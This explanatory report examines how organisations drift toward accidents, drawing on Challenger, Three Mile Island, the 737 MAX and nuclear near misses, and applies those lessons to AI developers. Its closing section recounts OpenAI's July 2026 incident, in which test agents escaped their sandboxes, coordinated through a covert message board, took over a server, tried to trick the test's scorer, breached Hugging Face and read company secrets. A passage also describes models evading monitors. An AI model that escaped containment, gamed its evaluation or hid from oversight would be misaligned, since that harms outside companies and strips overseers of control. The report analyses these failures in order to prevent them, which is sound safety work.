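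These decisions are evidence that commercial pressure does not always override caution. But all of them followed the Hugging Face attack, when politicians, journalists and the companies' own staff were watching closely and another accident would have been unusually damaging. They are weaker evidence of what a developer would do under less scrutiny with a rival close behind. Anthropic's delay also shows that a company can stop without a written pledge, although outsiders then have no rule to hold it to next time.

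### Liability, audits and pay

Liability changes a company's incentives by making it pay for harm to outsiders. In the earlier example, a company liable for the full $300 of expected harm would choose the hour of safety work. Tom's Hardware reported that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the chips for training advanced models, pointed to civil and criminal liability when he rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown.

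Liability is a limited deterrent because a company cannot pay more than it has. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3 trillion in late November. If a launch carried a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $100 billion. But the shareholders could lose at most $1.3 trillion, so their expected loss would be only $13 billion. They would refuse to spend $20 billion on safeguards that removed the danger, even though this would prevent $100 billion of expected harm. A catastrophe that killed most people might also leave no court to enforce damages.

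Gabriel Weil (2024), a law professor, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts add punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. However, judges would have to estimate how close an accident came to disaster, and the approach works only if smaller accidents happen first.

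Mandatory audits can take place before any harm occurs. They also address the central difficulty in the multitask model, because a company can reward safety work if an auditor is able to judge it. If every American developer has to spend the same two months on an audit, none falls behind the others. Foreign rivals could still gain ground, but Mathur cites Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind.

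Audits can also distort incentives, however. If the auditor counts completed tests and signed forms, staff may concentrate on those and neglect dangers that nobody knows how to test for, as a teacher neglects skills that are not on the exam. The auditor's interests may also differ from the public's.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits of industrial plants. When plants chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. When the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings rechecked, the auditors reported more honestly and the plants polluted less. Pollution is much easier to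 measure than the safety of an AI model, but a government could copy the rules on who selects and pays the auditor for AI audits.

Illinois's law on advanced AI, SB 315, requires audits. Developers can try to weaken such laws. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring independent evaluations, undoing most of the Illinois law. Under the draft, the federal government could halt training only by proving an imminent risk to a court, and each order would expire after 45 days. The draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's November essay, in which he called for mandatory audits and for regulators with the power to block training.

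Liability and audits will not change how researchers work day to day unless the company also changes what it rewards. Since 2015, for example, British regulators have required banks to be able to recover senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years, so that bankers cannot keep the reward for a risk that later turns out badly. An AI developer could similarly hold back part of a launch bonus, although this would not help with a disaster so large that nobody could collect the money.

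Shares are harder to deal with, because they reward safety staff for the launches those staff are supposed to question. A tester with $5 million in shares gains $500,000 if a launch raises the price by 10%. Shares also give her some reason for caution, since an accident could ruin the company, but their price need not reflect harm to outsiders, and she may be able to sell before an accident. Developers could instead pay the people who approve launches in cash, but they would probably have to offer a lot of it, because those people could earn shares by moving to the research team.

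## Gradual drift, complexity and the limits of redundancy

People who work under constant deadlines may gradually change their idea of what is safe. A team that skips part of a check without consequence is likely to skip it again, and new colleagues may learn the shortened check as the proper one. In her study of the *Challenger* launch, Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*, in which repeated departures from a safety standard come to seem acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong.

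### The seals on *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Each of its two booster rockets was a stack of steel cases full of solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first, sealed each joint, and a layer of putty shielded them from hot gas. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. By that standard, any burn on a ring meant that the design was not working.

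| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Damage to main rings in two joints | Accepted it, on a calculation that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed main rings, and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable" |
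| April 1985 | A main ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 | NASA restricted further launches, then waived the restriction each time |

After the 1984 calculation, the standard allowed some damage to the rings instead of none. A ring had held pressure in a laboratory test with 0.095 inches missing, so the supposed maximum loss of 0.090 inches seemed to leave a small margin. The ring from April 1985 had lost nearly twice that maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, blamed a leak test too weak to detect a bad ring, and later boosters had a stronger test.

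Mulloy also imposed a formal launch constraint, which in practice meant he had to explain at each flight review why the latest damage still fell within NASA's experience. He waived the constraint six times in a row before *Challenger*'s last flight. The Presidential Commission found that the two most senior levels of shuttle management did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

The flight of January 1985 had been the coldest so far, with the rings at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring sprang back when the metal around it moved. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

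On the evening before *Challenger*'s launch, forecasters expected about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F. NASA managers questioned the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it while their engineers still objected. Barkett and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the burden of proof. Engineers used to have to show that a flight was safe, but now anyone who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers.

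They could have made a stronger case with data NASA already had by including the flights without damage. Damage had occurred on flights at 53°F and at 75°F, so temperature seemed to matter little among the damaged flights alone. The Presidential Commission later plotted both groups and found that all four flights below 65°F had signs of heat on the rings between the cases, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered.

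### Why the risk seemed acceptable

In a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reproduces, Vaughan writes that engineering analysis and later successes had convinced people that it was safe to fly. She rejected the explanation that managers making such decisions knew the danger and gambled, writing that nobody was playing "Russian roulette".

Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how the warnings looked at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one without, which suggested that engineers had fixed the problem. Others seemed weak because they came from unusual circumstances, such as record cold, that nobody expected to recur. Once damage became frequent, it looked like the machine's normal behaviour. Many parts had problems on every mission, so a burnt ring did not stand out.

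Safe flights were also much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each launch had a one in 25 chance of disaster, there was a 38% chance (0.96²⁴) that the first 24 would all return safely. Even if the chance of disaster was one in ten, there was an 8% chance that they would.

The Presidential Commission put more weight on missing information, and thought it highly unlikely that the people who approved the Challenger launch would have done so if they had known all the facts. Vaughan replies that everyone at NASA knew the O-rings had a history of damage, and that the problem was how they interpreted it. Better reporting might have prevented the accident if the Commission is right, but on Vaughan's account the reports would also have had to challenge a shared belief that the damage was safe.

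The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 supports her argument, though not conclusively. After *Challenger*, NASA replaced managers, recorded every anomaly and let engineers attend all levels of flight review. It then got used to pieces of insulating foam hitting the shuttle, until one fatally damaged *Columbia*. But NASA never gave its new safety office the direct authority the Commission had recommended, so the accident was not a fair test of the Commission's full plan.

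Vaughan also found that NASA always stopped flying to fix a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. Drift is most likely when a problem is ambiguous and the organisation appears to be surviving it.

### Work that moves towards the edge

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explains how a whole organisation can drift in this way. He pictures everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways of working to keep their workload bearable. Both tend to move the work towards an accident.

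People can usually tell when a shortcut saves money or effort, but they may discover the limit of safe operation only by crossing it. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen's diagram of the causes includes equipment that a shipyard had added, overloaded lorries, too many passengers, unsuitable berths and pressure to save time. Each department was trying to do its own work cheaply, and none could see how much of the safety margin the others had used.

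An AI developer's testing could drift in the same way. If the developer tests one model for 30 days and shortens the tests by 10% for each new model, the eleventh model gets about ten days (30 × 0.9¹⁰). No single cut exceeds three days, and each looks small compared with the previous schedule.

Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help for long, because people adapt to them, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. He thought it more promising to identify the limit of safe operation, make it visible and let people practise working near it. Safety campaigns could counter the drift towards that limit, but only while managers kept them up.

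*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. This suggests that the pressures Rasmussen described are enough to cause drift, but the modellers built those pressures into the simulation, so the results cannot show how strong the pressures are in a real company.

### Four mechanisms at AI developers

Barkett and colleagues trace the drift to four mechanisms, which they illustrate with *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

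At Three Mile Island, the operators' informal fixes for small faults had become standard practice. Their training covered the faults they expected, but not the combination that followed when the relief valve stuck open. Some control room instruments also contradicted each other. As a result, the operators misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor when they made important decisions.

After its rival Airbus announced a more efficient aircraft, Boeing chose to fit larger engines to the existing 737 because designing a new plane would have taken longer and cost more. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS was at first meant only for rare, steep climbs, but Boeing later let it act in more situations and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. On both flights the sensor gave false readings,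 and the pilots could not overcome the software.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, add that Boeing pointed regulators to the software's good record on a military tanker, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways. Boeing employees had also done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. When the FAA's engineers raised concerns, its managers overruled them.

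| Mechanism | Example from an older disaster | Counterpart that Barkett and colleagues see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's late launch schedule | Competition between companies, and between the US and China |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles that returned with damaged seals | Good test scores and launches without visible harm |
| Structural secrecy | Fault reports at Three Mile Island that never reached anyone able to act | Safety teams, product teams and leaders who see different information |
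| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing staff certifying Boeing's aircraft | Developers that write, run and enforce their own safety rules |

The comparison is strongest for the false assurance that comes from past success. A developer that has released ten models without a catastrophe has learned little about an eleventh that can do things the others could not, just as NASA learned little about launching in cold weather from its warm-weather flights. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier model launches as precedent rather than proof, and widening a model's use only when there is positive evidence that it is safe.

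"Erosion" describes the change in AI oversight less accurately, because AI developers have mostly supervised themselves from the start, whereas the FAA had real independence to lose. Some developers also gave outside evaluators more access in late 2026. In addition, AI has few mature standards to deviate from. Barkett and colleagues reply that in a new industry current practice becomes the standard, so staff may have nothing stricter to compare it with.

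One proposed way to distinguish drift from learning is to look at what prompts a developer to change its rules. Changes should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, and competitors' moves if it is drifting. The sycophancy check that OpenAI added after its 2025 update looks like learning. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause, which it justified by pointing to rivals, looks more like drift. But that change was deliberate, while the people in Vaughan's account did not realise how far they had moved. A longer record of changes would be more informative than either example.

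### What a collection of disasters cannot show

Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that these cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. If 200 companies drift and one has a disaster, anyone who studies the disaster will find drift, even though only 0.5% of the drifting companies had a disaster. To find out whether drift raises the risk, researchers would also need the accident rate at companies that kept to their standards. NASA made a similar mistake when it looked for an effect of temperature only among the damaged flights.

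Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies in the oil, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries, which found signs of these mechanisms in every industry. This suggests that drift is common. If so, most cases must end without a major accident, because major accidents are rare.

NASA flew the space shuttle 135 times, usually with several known faults, and lost the shuttle on two of those flights. That gives a rough failure rate, for one organisation, of about one flight in 68. The great majority of the faults NASA tolerated never destroyed anything. The same failure rate would be disastrous for a technology that could kill millions of people in one accident.

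### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some systems would have serious accidents even if nobody let standards slip. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he defined such systems by two conditions. One is *interactive complexity*, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. The other is *tight coupling*, meaning that a fault in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in.

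A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle over one course rarely disrupts the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and its engineers can work out most of the ways it might fail. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. *Organizational Risks*, a chapter of the survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, mentions a maintenance tag at Three Mile Island that hung over the indicator lights for valves in the emergency water supply and kept the operators from noticing that a critical valve was closed. Each fault was trivial on its own, and few designers would have thought to consider them together.

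Perrow also argued that complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. In a complex system, people on the spot need the freedom to investigate and improvise, but a tightly coupled system leaves no time to improvise and so needs strict procedures and central control. An organisation that faces both cannot fully meet either need, and Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

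Kroll and colleagues argue that people usually knew about the hazards behind disasters in complex systems but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. They call it a common misconception that such disasters come from interactions nobody could have foreseen. Three Mile Island partly supports their view, since the reactor supplier's engineers had warned about a similar incident. But knowing that a valve may stick is different from predicting the whole sequence of events in an accident. The disagreement matters for policy because better management can prevent most accidents if the hazards are known, whereas unforeseeable accidents call for simpler technology or for not using the technology at all.

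### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Carrier crews launch and land jets about a minute apart on a short deck crowded with fuel and weapons, and many of the sailors are barely 20, yet serious accidents are rare. Organisations like these, which run a hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, are called *high-reliability organisations*.

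The researchers attributed these results to leaders who put safety first and funded it, several people checking the same thing, constant training, and learning from small mistakes. They also found an answer to Perrow's management problem. Carrier crews follow the chain of command in routine work, but when the pace rises, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. When a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck, officers diverted airborne planes to bases ashore until someone found the tool, and honoured him at a ceremony the next day.

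High-reliability research has its own selection problem, because it began with organisations that had avoided disaster. Other organisations may have had the same habits and failed anyway. An aircraft carrier's crew also works with familiar planes and repeats the same operation thousands of times, so it soon discovers its mistakes.

### Sagan's study of nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. That history seemed to favour high-reliability theory over Perrow's, because the United States had kept thousands of weapons ready for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion or war. Sagan searched formerly classified archives for near misses that this record might not show.

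Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) recounts an incident from Sagan's book. When American forces went on alert during the Cuban missile crisis, an Atlas long-range missile stood ready for a test launch at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Crews put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base. On 26 October 1962, near the height of the crisis, they launched the test missile over the Pacific as scheduled. Soviet observers who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack. The test programme and the alert were each sensible, but nobody responsible for either had considered how they might look together.

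The other involved a safeguard against false alarms. A large radar at Thule, in Greenland, scanned for Soviet missiles. If the base went silent, commanders would need to know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or its communications had failed. The Air Force therefore kept a B-52 bomber, armed with four hydrogen bombs, circling nearby to report whether the base was still there.

On 21 January 1968, seat cushions that a crew member had put near a heating vent caught fire. The crew bailed out, and one of them died. The bomber crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States stopped keeping nuclear bombers in the air on alert the next day.

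Sagan considered what would have happened if the bomber, which was meant to prevent false alarms, had hit the radar, or if one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion near the base. Commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, as they expected to in a Soviet attack, and could easily have mistaken the accident for one.

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that organisations had learned less than they could have, partly because of cover-ups. His critics could answer that the safeguards did work, since no bomb produced a nuclear explosion and no war began. But a near miss fits both theories, because it shows that one barrier failed and another held. The lack of a war does not settle which theory is right either. If there had been ten near misses, each with a 2% chance of starting a war, the chance of avoiding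 war every time would still have been 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

### Which conditions hold for AI development

AI development has interactive complexity. *Organizational Risks* describes an accident at OpenAI in which researchers tidying some code reversed the sign of the reward used in training, so the model learned to produce the text people had rated worst. By morning it was writing sexually explicit text. The same bug had also reversed the part of training that kept its language natural. Either error alone would probably have produced gibberish, which is easy to spot and fairly harmless, but together they produced fluent text.

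Coupling varies with the activity. Updates and training runs usually leave time to recover, because developers can withdraw or pause them. An AI agent with access to other computers leaves much less time, and a stolen model leaves none. Barkett and colleagues note that agents escaped an OpenAI test in July 2026 by exploiting several weaknesses one after another.

AI developers meet few of the conditions that helped aircraft carriers operate safely. They replace their main technology every few months, so lessons about one model may not apply to the next. They get plenty of practice with minor faults but none with the catastrophes they most want to prevent. Competition also makes it harder for their leaders to pause work, whereas a navy can send its aircraft ashore while the crew looks for a missing tool.

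Some habits may still transfer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) relates its proposed rules for safety researchers to high-reliability principles, such as a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to simplify, and recommends public audits and outside criticism. These practices seem sensible and fairly cheap, but the case for them rests on analogy with other industries.

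Perrow's theory suggests that loosening the coupling is more promising, because it helps even with faults nobody predicted. A developer could limit how quickly its agents act, restrict which systems they can reach, and require a wait before each new use, as Anthropic has promised to do in its own research. *Organizational Risks* similarly advises developers to focus on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes, since they are unlikely to prevent every accident.

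### The arithmetic of backups

Engineers usually guard against a failure by adding *redundancy*, a second safeguard that works if the first does not. If each of two safeguards fails once in 100 times and the failures are independent, both fail together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000. A third independent safeguard would reduce this to once in a million.

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several safeguards at once because they share a weakness. Let each safeguard still fail once in 100 times, but let 10% of those failures come from a cause that disables both. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.001, and each safeguard fails for its own reasons with a probability of 0.009. The chance that both fail is about

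0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108,

or about 1 in 930. The pair is nearly 11 times less reliable than it looked. A third safeguard with the same weakness barely helps, because

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.0010007,

which is still about 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared part to 5% of failures does more. With only two safeguards, the chance that both fail falls to about 1 in 1,700.

Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply the small failure probabilities of individual components, get a tiny number and then ignore the risk. Those probabilities may come from the manufacturer and may assume perfect maintenance.

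*Challenger*'s two O-rings shared a weakness. In a 1977 test, high pressure bent the metal and opened the joint slightly, though the designers had expected it to close. The opening made it harder for both rings to seal, and cold made both slower to spring back into the gap. NASA engineers objected in writing in 1978 and 1979. In December 1982 NASA stopped classifying the joint as having a reliable backup, and in March 1983, days before a launch, it waived its own rule requiring one. The Presidential Commission found that managers at NASA and Thiokol still believed the second ring would work in all but exceptional cases.

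Even the leak test made the seals more vulnerable. Technicians blew air between the rings to check that they sealed, but the air could also blow holes in the putty, and these holes directed jets of hot gas at the main ring. NASA had raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch so that putty could not hide a leaking ring. At the lower pressures, one of the first nine flights had damage in a joint between the cases. After the increase, more than half of flights did. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect but accepted it because they wanted a reliable test.

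AI safeguards can share weaknesses too. A developer might test a model before launch and then use a second model to monitor it. If the first model has learned to recognise when it is being checked, it could behave well in the tests and also hide its intentions from the monitor. A monitor trained on the same data as the first model may have the same blind spots. Deadline pressure can also shorten the tests, weaken the monitoring and leave the security team short of staff all at once.

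Sagan also objects that backups can make people less careful. A reviewer who knows that a colleague will check the same work may read it less closely. Two reviewers who each miss one serious fault in 100 when working alone might each miss one in ten when they rely on each other. Even if their mistakes are independent, the pair then misses one in 100, which is no better than one careful reviewer, and if they relax any further, the pair does worse.

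Managers may also use a backup as a reason to accept more risk. Thiokol justified flying with damaged main rings partly by assuming that the backup ring would hold.

Rasmussen noticed that the loss of one defence often has no visible effect while the others still work, so nobody repairs it. A developer can check for this by planting a known fault and testing whether each safeguard catches it when the others are switched off. It can also have separate teams build the safeguards using different methods, and avoid telling reviewers whether anyone else will check their work.

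## How OpenAI handled the warning signs before the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents ran their own commands inside its systems and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times in the seven weeks before the attack. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a dated account of what staff noticed and did.

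The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in *sandboxes* (isolated computing environments) and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The test included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

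OpenAI's board committee could halt a release, but that power was little help because the main model was for internal use only. An internal team and on-call staff were responsible for the early decisions, which were about whether to stop a training run or a test.

### The sightings in May and June

The agents were supposed to work separately, but they all got software from a shared server. On 12 May an agent in training left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

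OpenAI has not said which team this was, what rule it followed or whom it told. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writes that the team decided not to interfere and not to tell management. This goes further than OpenAI's account, which leaves open whether the team told a manager who then did nothing. The team may also have taken the behaviour for an ordinary fault. Models often find unintended ways to earn a reward, which researchers call *reward hacking*, and OpenAI's staff regularly fix such problems. If the team was running the training, it could presumably have stopped the training.

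One person who knew everything OpenAI's staff knew would probably have closed the route to the internet and paused the training until the message board was gone. Waiting was harmful because training reinforces whatever behaviour works. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the runs that produced the research model.

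On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before the alert, but responders apparently learned this only on 5 July.

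Staff responding to a security alarm usually find the source and judge whether it is hostile. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so staff who traced the alarm to one could easily have thought they had explained it. The officer who took the radar report at Pearl Harbor made a similar mistake when he assumed that the aircraft were American. OpenAI describes the on-call staff as giving advice, so somebody else, whom the company has not identified, may have had the authority to stop the test.

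Stopping would probably have been cheap. When OpenAI took the server offline the following week, its cybersecurity tests were running again after about two days. Suppose a pause of that length costs $1 million in delayed work, and an attack on another company costs OpenAI $100 million. If the pause would prevent the attack, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above

$1 million ÷ $100 million = 0.01,

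or 1%. The figures are invented, but a single actor who knew about the May sightings, the June alarm and the loss of the server would probably have put the chance higher than that. The on-call staff may have known about only the alarm.

### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server, and it stopped working. The next day responders found unauthorised user accounts and programs on it. They took it offline, preserved its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident, and on 6 July OpenAI reported the weakness to the company that makes the software.

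Much of this work was competent, but it followed the routine for repairing a damaged service. Allison expected organisations to look for solutions close to the symptom, and the responders did so when they fixed the server but left the model unchanged. The research model had trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were available, and fixing the server could not undo what the model had learned.

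OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at this point, or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Yet the team had seen the board in May, and the responders had identified it in June. This is an example of what Vaughan called structural secrecy, since two groups had crucial information that their leaders lacked. It is unclear whether anyone tried to hide or report it.

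The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight that night. OpenAI has not disclosed who approved the restart. A single informed decision-maker would probably have kept the research model out of hacking tests until someone had examined its behaviour in training, even if tests of other models resumed.

### From Hugging Face's announcement to OpenAI's discovery

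The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach, but it did not know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Asking this is sensible when a supplier has been hacked, but the routine assumes that the company asking is a possible victim. OpenAI says it had not yet connected the breach with its own agents.

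OpenAI already had evidence of a connection. In May, agents had used Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally left exposed online, and on 5 July responders found that agents had taken over one of OpenAI's servers in late June. Anyone who knew both facts would have had good reason to check the agents' records and warn Hugging Face as soon as it made its announcement. The three-day delay came after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, but it left the tests running, and on 19 July agents attacked OpenAI's own systems.

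A security tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC that day. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and credentials, from a system OpenAI uses to store them.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and told Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own breach. The two companies then realised that they might be investigating the same incident. As at the Hixon level crossing, each organisation had part of the explanation. This time they compared their information, but only after the harm had occurred.

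OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It then responded much faster. Teams reported regularly to executives, and on 21 July OpenAI announced its role and promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026). It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

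### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it. They already knew how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

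Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent that found the message board wrote, "We've found other agents!" Anyone reading the reasoning at the time would have had plenty of warning. OpenAI already monitored models' reasoning, but mainly when its own staff used the models for coding, and much less in research tests like this one.

The investigators could not explain the decisions that OpenAI's staff made, because the company's own investigation was outside their remit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and looked almost entirely at the week of the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published. They wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from omissions they had marked. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators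 in future had influenced some of their drafting and editing choices.

In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened. He thought the later attack on OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. May and June matter more for understanding the organisation, because staff had the most time to act then. No outsider has published an investigation of those months.

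### The employees' emails

On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack. According to the full story, carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, the employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

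The reporters saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than memory alone, but they did not name the executives who replied or date the exchange. Employees told them that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

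OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some development. In his published comments, he did not deny that the exchange took place.

NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November, cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. In 2023, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo about the danger of Chinese spying, and gave it to some board members after an outsider had hacked the company. Most of these warnings were about people stealing OpenAI's technology, not about agents breaking out.

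Another complaint in the Reuters report is closer to what went wrong in July. Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including test sandboxes. They said that employees often modified these tools and that the company did not always test the changes for security problems. OpenAI replied that it now reviews the tools regularly. Reuters and the *New York Times* both relied on unnamed sources and may have spoken to some of the same people.

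Outsiders also had trouble reaching the right people at OpenAI. Patrick Wardle, of the non-profit Objective-See Foundation, told the *Times* that his team's report of a serious flaw stalled in OpenAI's official reporting programme in September. The report reached the right engineers after he wrote to Stuckey and to friends at the company, and OpenAI fixed the problem, but someone without those contacts might have waited much longer.

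### Routine, gamble or surprise

There are three plausible explanations for why nobody stopped the tests in time.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of routines and information | Two groups of staff had noticed the message board, but response leaders did not know about it | Executives had heard months earlier that monitoring was weak |
| Knowing gamble on speed | Executives reportedly put release dates ahead of better monitoring | The main model was not meant for release, and OpenAI shut it down once leaders understood what had happened |
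| Technical surprise | Agents used software flaws that nobody had known about, and cooperated on an unprecedented scale | Staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July |

The first escape could reasonably have surprised OpenAI. It did not know that its shared server had the weaknesses the agents used, and it calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without permission. But the general danger was already known. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had published a report in May on 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, some by breaking out of sandboxes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all supplied information for the report.

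OpenAI also replayed the agents' recorded activity through its new monitoring system to test whether better monitoring would have helped. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This suggests that the attack was detectable, but the test was easy because the engineers who expanded the system already knew what the agents had done.

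Surprise cannot be the whole explanation, even if both results are set aside. By 5 July the responders knew that agents had taken over a server, and a cautious organisation could have stopped the tests without knowing how the next escape would happen.

The emails are the best evidence that the executives gambled. If they understood that the tests were poorly monitored and kept to the schedule anyway, they knowingly accepted some risk. However, the employees warned about monitoring in general, probably before anyone had seen the message board. Accepting that risk is different from learning in June that agents were working together against the company's controls and letting them continue, and nobody has published evidence that executives knew what the agents were doing.

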